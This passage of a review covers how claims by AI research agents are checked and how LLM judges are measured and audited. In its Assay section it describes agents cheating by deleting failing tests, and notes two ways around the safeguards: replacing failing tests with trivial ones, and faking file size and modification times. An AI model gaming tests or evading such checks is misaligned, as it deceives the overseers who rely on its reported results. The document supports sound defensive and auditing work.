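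This is more precise than the expiry dates in the First Principles Framework, which can lapse while the code stays the same. But an expiry date can catch changes that a fingerprint misses, such as new hardware or a surge in traffic.

Tiwari and colleagues simulated random edits to four modules at a time in five public code repositories. Assay required agents to recheck from 7.9% of claims (in FastAPI) to 81.9% (in Gin), depending on how closely the modules were connected. Linking each claim to the whole repository would require rechecking every claim. Linking it only to its own module would miss 23% to 68% of the necessary rechecks, according to the paper. These percentages of missed rechecks seem to be averages over simulated edits, so an edit that affects one claim counts as much as one that affects a hundred. The paper's other figures imply that this method would miss 30% to 93% of the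 necessary rechecks across all edits combined, which strengthens the case for Assay.

Assay also controls which changes enter the main code, without using a language model. Small changes need passing tests and an independent reviewer, while changes to widely used code also need a person's approval. If a reviewer objects to a claim three times, the dispute goes to a person. A person must also approve any reduction in the number of tests, which stops an agent from deleting a test that its code fails.

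In 12 scripted scenarios, Assay allowed all three honest changes and blocked all nine attempts to cheat. Tiwari and colleagues wrote both the cheats and the defences, and they call for independent testing. An agent could probably get around the rule on the number of tests by replacing each failing test with a trivial one. Assay also reuses a file's old fingerprint if the file's size and modification time have not changed, and an agent could fake both. *K-Dense BYOK* does not accept a matching size and modification time as proof that a file is unchanged.

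The bookkeeping is fast. For FastAPI's 1,142 files, a full index took about half a second, and an update after one edit took about a tenth of a second. These times exclude rerunning the tests, which will usually take far longer.

### Which failures remain

These systems have the most checks for references and numbers, and the fewest for the grade itself:

| Failure | Check that can find it | What still gets through |
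|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Lookup in several indexes | Inventions that other papers have cited |
| The source does not support the claim | Comparison with the relevant passage | Sources that the checker cannot open, and errors in the source itself |
| The report omits contrary evidence | Contradiction transparency | Studies the agent never found |
| The number belongs to another run | Tracing to a labelled log entry, or running the code again | Errors smaller than the tolerance |
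| The score is the best of many runs | Running the code again | Lucky results that a saved model reproduces |
| The number is too precise | None in these systems | Every case |
| The code does something else | Comparison of the method with the code | Differences that most of the judges miss |
| The evidence is out of date | Retraction lists for papers, fingerprints for code | Changes in hardware, data or use |
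| The grade is too high | Science One's search for overclaiming, NIST's sufficiency probe, and the evidence scores in *Plato’s Cave* | Unknown, because nobody has compared these checks with expert grades |
| The finding does not apply to the user's decision | None in these systems | Every case |

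## Measuring the checkers and planning an audit

In most of these checks, a language model makes the final judgment, such as whether a source supports a claim. Another model would judge some cases differently, so the measured error rate depends on the judging model as well as the agent. Three of the studies described earlier show how large this effect can be.

### The same papers under two judges

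*Into the Unknown* used an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, to judge the integrity of papers written by AI agents. A paper passed only if it met every integrity criterion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 30 of those papers and had an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge them with the same instructions, criteria and scoring code.

| Developer of the agent | Papers | Criteria failed, OpenAI judge | Criteria failed, Anthropic judge |
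|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put the three groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents first. This is reassuring because one judge is from OpenAI and the other is from a competitor. But the OpenAI judge passed 6 of the 30 papers and the Anthropic judge passed 12. They disagreed about eight papers, seven of which passed only under the Anthropic judge. Their kappa for whole papers works out to about 0.39.

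The all-or-nothing pass mark magnifies small differences in strictness. The benchmark has about 18 integrity criteria per paper. If a paper has a 10% chance of failing each criterion, independently of the others, it has a 15% chance of passing them all. Lowering the chance of failing each one to 5% raises the chance of passing them all to 40%.

The doubling could be luck. If the judges were equally strict, eight disagreements would split at least as unevenly as seven to one about 7% of the time. The individual criteria give better evidence of a difference in strictness, since the Anthropic judge failed 5.4 points fewer per paper on average (p = 0.014). Inconsistent grading by each judge does not explain the disagreements. When either judge graded a paper again, it repeated at least 93% of its verdicts, but the two judges agreed on only 82% of criteria.

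The results do not show that the Anthropic judge favoured Anthropic's agents. It reduced their failure rate the most, by 8.6 points, but the differences between the three groups were within chance. OpenAI's agents had a failure rate of only 3.5% to begin with, and it fell by 63%, compared with 51% for Anthropic's agents. The two judges also ran in different programs with different access to files, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the developer. Nobody has determined which judge was right on the 438 verdicts where they disagreed, so it is unclear which is closer to a human expert.

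### One criterion that changed the rankings

Gumus compared judges on medical answers from four agents. The main judge was Gemma 4 and the second was Laguna S 2.1, a model from another family. On 169 answers they made 1,772 paired decisions and agreed on 90% of them (kappa = 0.79).

That figure doesn't show how seriously the judges disagreed about one criterion, the penalty for citing an irrelevant source as support. Laguna applied it to 43% of the answers, Gemma to 1%, and a third judge to 5%. Each answer had about ten criteria, but this one accounted for about 71 of the 180 disagreements.

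The penalty removes four of the 10 to 12 available points, so it changed which agents could be ranked. In the main test, Gemma's scores were too close to rank any of the six pairs of agents, while Laguna's scores ranked three pairs. Without the penalty, neither judge's scores could rank any pair. The study's main finding did not depend on the judge. In the main test, 26.3% of answers lost the point awarded for wording that matches the certainty when Gemma graded them, and 27.7% lost it when Laguna did.

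The rubric does not specify whether to penalise a source that the agent describes as indirect. The judges also saw only the answer and a list of article numbers, so they had to guess from the answer whether each article was relevant. Using a better model would not fix either problem. An auditor should therefore report agreement for each criterion, because a high average can hide a criterion that judges interpret differently.

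### A checklist for each question

Jeong first asked models to score biomedical answers on broad qualities. The Spearman correlation between two judges' scores was 0.35, where 1 means the judges ranked the answers in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Jeong then had a model write five to eight specific criteria for each question and froze the list before any grading. The correlation rose to 0.82.

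Each criterion has a weight w from 1 to 3. The judge gives it a verdict v of 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if the answer partly meets it and 0 if not:

score = sum of (w × v) / sum of w

One question is whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. Its seven criteria have a total weight of 18. One, with a weight of 3, requires acknowledging that no such treatment has entered clinical trials. Another, with a weight of 2, requires citing real preclinical evidence. An answer that misses the first, partly meets the second and fully meets the rest scores (18 − 3 − 1) / 18, or 0.78.

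The improvement shows that models can apply a specific list more consistently than a vague standard, but not that the lists are right. The model that wrote them could consult Jeong's model-written reference answers, which mostly cited sources that did not support the answers' claims. If a mistake passed from a reference answer into a checklist, every judge would repeat it and agreement would stay high.

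### Why agreement does not show that judges are right

Jarmak points out that two judges that pass everything always agree, but real judges can share less obvious faults. They may have learned from the same data or misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

Models that agree with each other may still be inaccurate. In Jeong's check of citations, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.755 with each other on which citations had the wrong source. A medically untrained human reader had a kappa of only 0.29 with GLM-5.1 and 0.51 with Opus. The reader may have been the one who was wrong, but we can't tell from the models' agreement with each other.

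Taking a vote among more models does not solve this. Jarmak cites an experiment by Bertalanič in which voting scored up to 32.3 percentage points below a method that always picked the correct answer when any model had proposed it. The gap came from cases in which one model was right and the others outvoted it.

To check whether a judge is right, an auditor needs known answers. In Jarmak's example, experts have identified 40 faulty claims and 80 sound ones. The judge flags 32 of the faulty claims, a sensitivity of 80%. It also flags 12 of the sound ones, so its specificity, the share of sound claims it passes, is 85%. Unlike overall accuracy, these two figures don't change merely because faults become more or less common.

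To measure a judge's sensitivity, an auditor has to seek out faulty claims. If 2% of claims are clearly faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, and if the judge misses one, its estimated sensitivity drops by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests drawing, for example, 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 faulty items, then reweighting the results to estimate how the judge would perform in normal use.

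### Designing a judge

A model judge should not decide anything that ordinary code can. In a pilot, Gumus found that the model sometimes flagged citations as fabricated when agents had retrieved them and sometimes missed fabricated ones, so a program did that check in the main test. Such programs also need a separate result for "could not check", which Jeong's first count of fabricated citations lacked.

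For everything else, it is best to ask one yes-or-no question at a time. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) looked for items on which language models and people disagreed in a 21-item checklist for a type of statistical study. One item asked whether a paper gave the size of each group for all the statistical models it tested. The language models often answered yes after finding the sizes for just one. The revised checklist asks about the final statistical model and about all the statistical models in separate questions.

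After the revision, agreement among five language models and one human expert, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same set of studies. Some of the gain came from dropping four items, including one on which the models matched the expert only about 10% of the time. Five of the six raters were models, so the figure largely measures the models' agreement with each other. But the best model's kappa with the expert also rose, from 0.52 to 0.73, so clearer questions probably helped.

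Simple tests can find bad criteria before an audit begins. Gumus gave the judge an empty answer, which should meet no criterion, but the judge applied the penalty for refusing to answer on 14 of 30 questions. Gumus then reworded that criterion to require an explicit refusal. Jarmak recommends reversing the order of two answers, padding an answer with irrelevant detail, and planting a single fault to see whether the verdict changes as it should. To test a support judge, an auditor could replace a correct source with another on the same topic.

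The judge should come from a different model family than the agent, since models may give higher scores to text that resembles their own. Models from different families can still make the same mistakes.

The auditor should also set the criteria, the sample and the pass mark before seeing any results. Gumus removed the irrelevant-source penalty after seeing the disagreement, and says so. An auditor who made such changes without disclosing them could choose the ranking. To prevent this in the next stage, Gumus froze 52 answers for physicians to grade and published the rule that decides which judge's results will count as primary. The physicians will not see the judges' verdicts or the agents' names.

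Human labels need checking as well. One annotator in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, and 75% of the labels stayed the same. Agreement between the study's two annotators rose from a kappa of 0.75 to 0.89 after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. The second annotator had already chosen the corrected label in all four cases.

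### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If an auditor knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, the share of claims it flags gives an estimate of the share that are faulty. The flags include the faulty claims it catches and the sound claims it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

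Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 20% of claims. The true rate is then (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. For a report with 60 claims, the expected numbers are:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6.9 | 5.1 | 12 |
| Passed | 1.7 | 46.3 | 48 |
| Total | 8.6 | 51.4 | 60 |

About five of the twelve flags are false alarms, and the judge misses about two faulty claims. The correction estimates how many claims are faulty but cannot identify which ones, so someone still has to read the flagged claims.

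The estimate also depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the auditor measured a specificity of 90% by testing the judge on 80 sound claims, the true figure could be from about 81% to 95%. The corrected error rate would then range from about 2% to 20%, before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity. If the specificity were 80%, false alarms alone could explain every flag.

### What a clean sample allows

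Suppose an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen claims from a year of an agent's reports and finds no errors. If 5% of the agent's claims were wrong, a sample of 60 would still contain no errors 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). At the usual 95% confidence level, this result therefore rules out error rates above about 5%, but not lower ones. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of claims checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors.

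This assumes the checker never misses an error. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 6%. The claims should also come from many reports, since claims in the same report often share sources and mistakes.

The calculation is different if the 60 claims are all the claims in one report, because checking every claim leaves no sampling error. The only remaining uncertainty about that report is whether the checks were right.

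### An audit of 60 claims

Suppose a research agent writes a report recommending that a company with 40 programmers require a second programmer to review every code change. The report makes 60 graded claims and cites 45 studies. The company wants to know whether the grades are good enough to act on.

The auditor first writes down what counts as an error, then marks the 12 claims that would change the recommendation if they were wrong. One is that reviewers find defects that automated tests miss, and another is that reviewing takes each programmer no more than three hours a week. The other 48 claims are background, such as how many large companies use code review.

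Software does most of the existence checking, so the audit covers all 45 references. At CiteAudit's false-alarm rate of about 5% on real manuscripts, the software would wrongly flag two or three references, and a person would look those up. In this example, all 45 exist.

Checking support and labels takes much longer, so the auditor checks all 12 decisive claims and a random 18 of the other 48. Two people grade these 30 claims separately. They see each claim, its sources and the written definitions, but not the agent's label or each other's answers. They answer narrow questions:

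- Does the source report this finding?
- Does the number belong to this comparison, and is it no more precise than the data allow?
- Did the study test exactly what the claim describes?
- Were the programmers and software similar to the company's?

Fixed rules then turn the answers into a grade. The graders keep their original answers when they discuss disagreements, so the auditor can see which questions they disagreed on. If they still can't agree on a grade, the auditor follows Jarmak's practice and uses the lower one.

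Suppose they find these errors:

| Claims | In the report | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Background | 48 | 18 | 2 | 48 × 2/18 ≈ 5.3 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 6 | about 9 |

The raw error rate is 6 in 30, or 20%, but the sample contains every decisive claim and fewer than half of the background claims. Reweighting for this gives an estimate of about 16% for the whole report, or roughly 9 of its 60 claims. The estimate is still rough, since the 95% interval for errors among the background claims runs from 2 to 14. The report could therefore contain between 6 and 18 errors in all.

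The auditor should also run a new search for evidence against the most important decisive claims, using different search terms from the agent's, in case the agent left out a study.

### How long it takes

Van der Kuil and colleagues cite a questionnaire-based estimate that a reviewer needs 30 to 60 minutes to judge the quality of one study. In the study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet described earlier, people took 31.5 minutes per trial to rate risk of bias. The expert who applied the checklist to van der Kuil and colleagues' education studies took about 20 minutes per study, but that checklist covers what a paper reports, not how good the study was.

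At 30 to 60 minutes per study, the reading time for two people would be:

| What they check | Studies to read | Total for both people |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 decisive claims | 10 | 10–20 hours |
| Those 12 and 18 random others | 24 | 24–48 hours |
| All 60 claims | 45 | 45–90 hours |

The middle option therefore takes each person 1.5 to 3 working days. Looking up flagged references, discussing disagreements and searching for contrary evidence would take extra time. None of the published figures come from software engineering, so the auditor should time the first few studies and revise the plan.

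An LLM judge could read the 30 unchecked claims and pick some for a person to examine, but one report has too few errors to calibrate the judge. If the judge caught five of the six errors that the graders found, its true sensitivity could be from 36% to almost 100%. A company that audits reports regularly could combine the labels from many of them until it had enough faulty claims to measure the judge's sensitivity properly.

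### When the decision should wait

The overall error rate matters less here than which claims failed. If the four decisive errors are labels that should have been "moderate" instead of "strong", the company might reasonably go ahead. But if one of them is the claim about three hours a week, and its source measured only the time spent writing comments, the company doesn't know how much time the policy would take.

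The company should not adopt the policy for all 40 programmers until it has that figure, but it doesn't need to wait for another published study. Two teams could try code review for a month and record their hours. The results would also come from the company's own programmers and software, which would remove the doubt about whether the finding applies.

A decision should also wait if the auditor cannot open the source for a decisive claim, if the graders still disagree and the lower grade would change the recommendation, or if the fresh search finds a good study with contrary results. Waiting is more justified when the decision is hard to reverse, such as moving all of a company's records to a new database and deleting the old one. Errors in background claims need correcting but rarely justify a delay.

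The audit has to be worth the time it takes. If each of the 40 programmers spends three hours a week on reviews, the policy takes 120 hours a week, so a 48-hour audit takes less than half the time that reviews take in the first week. For a choice that a team can undo in an afternoon, such as which program formats its code, trying the recommendation would take less time than auditing it.
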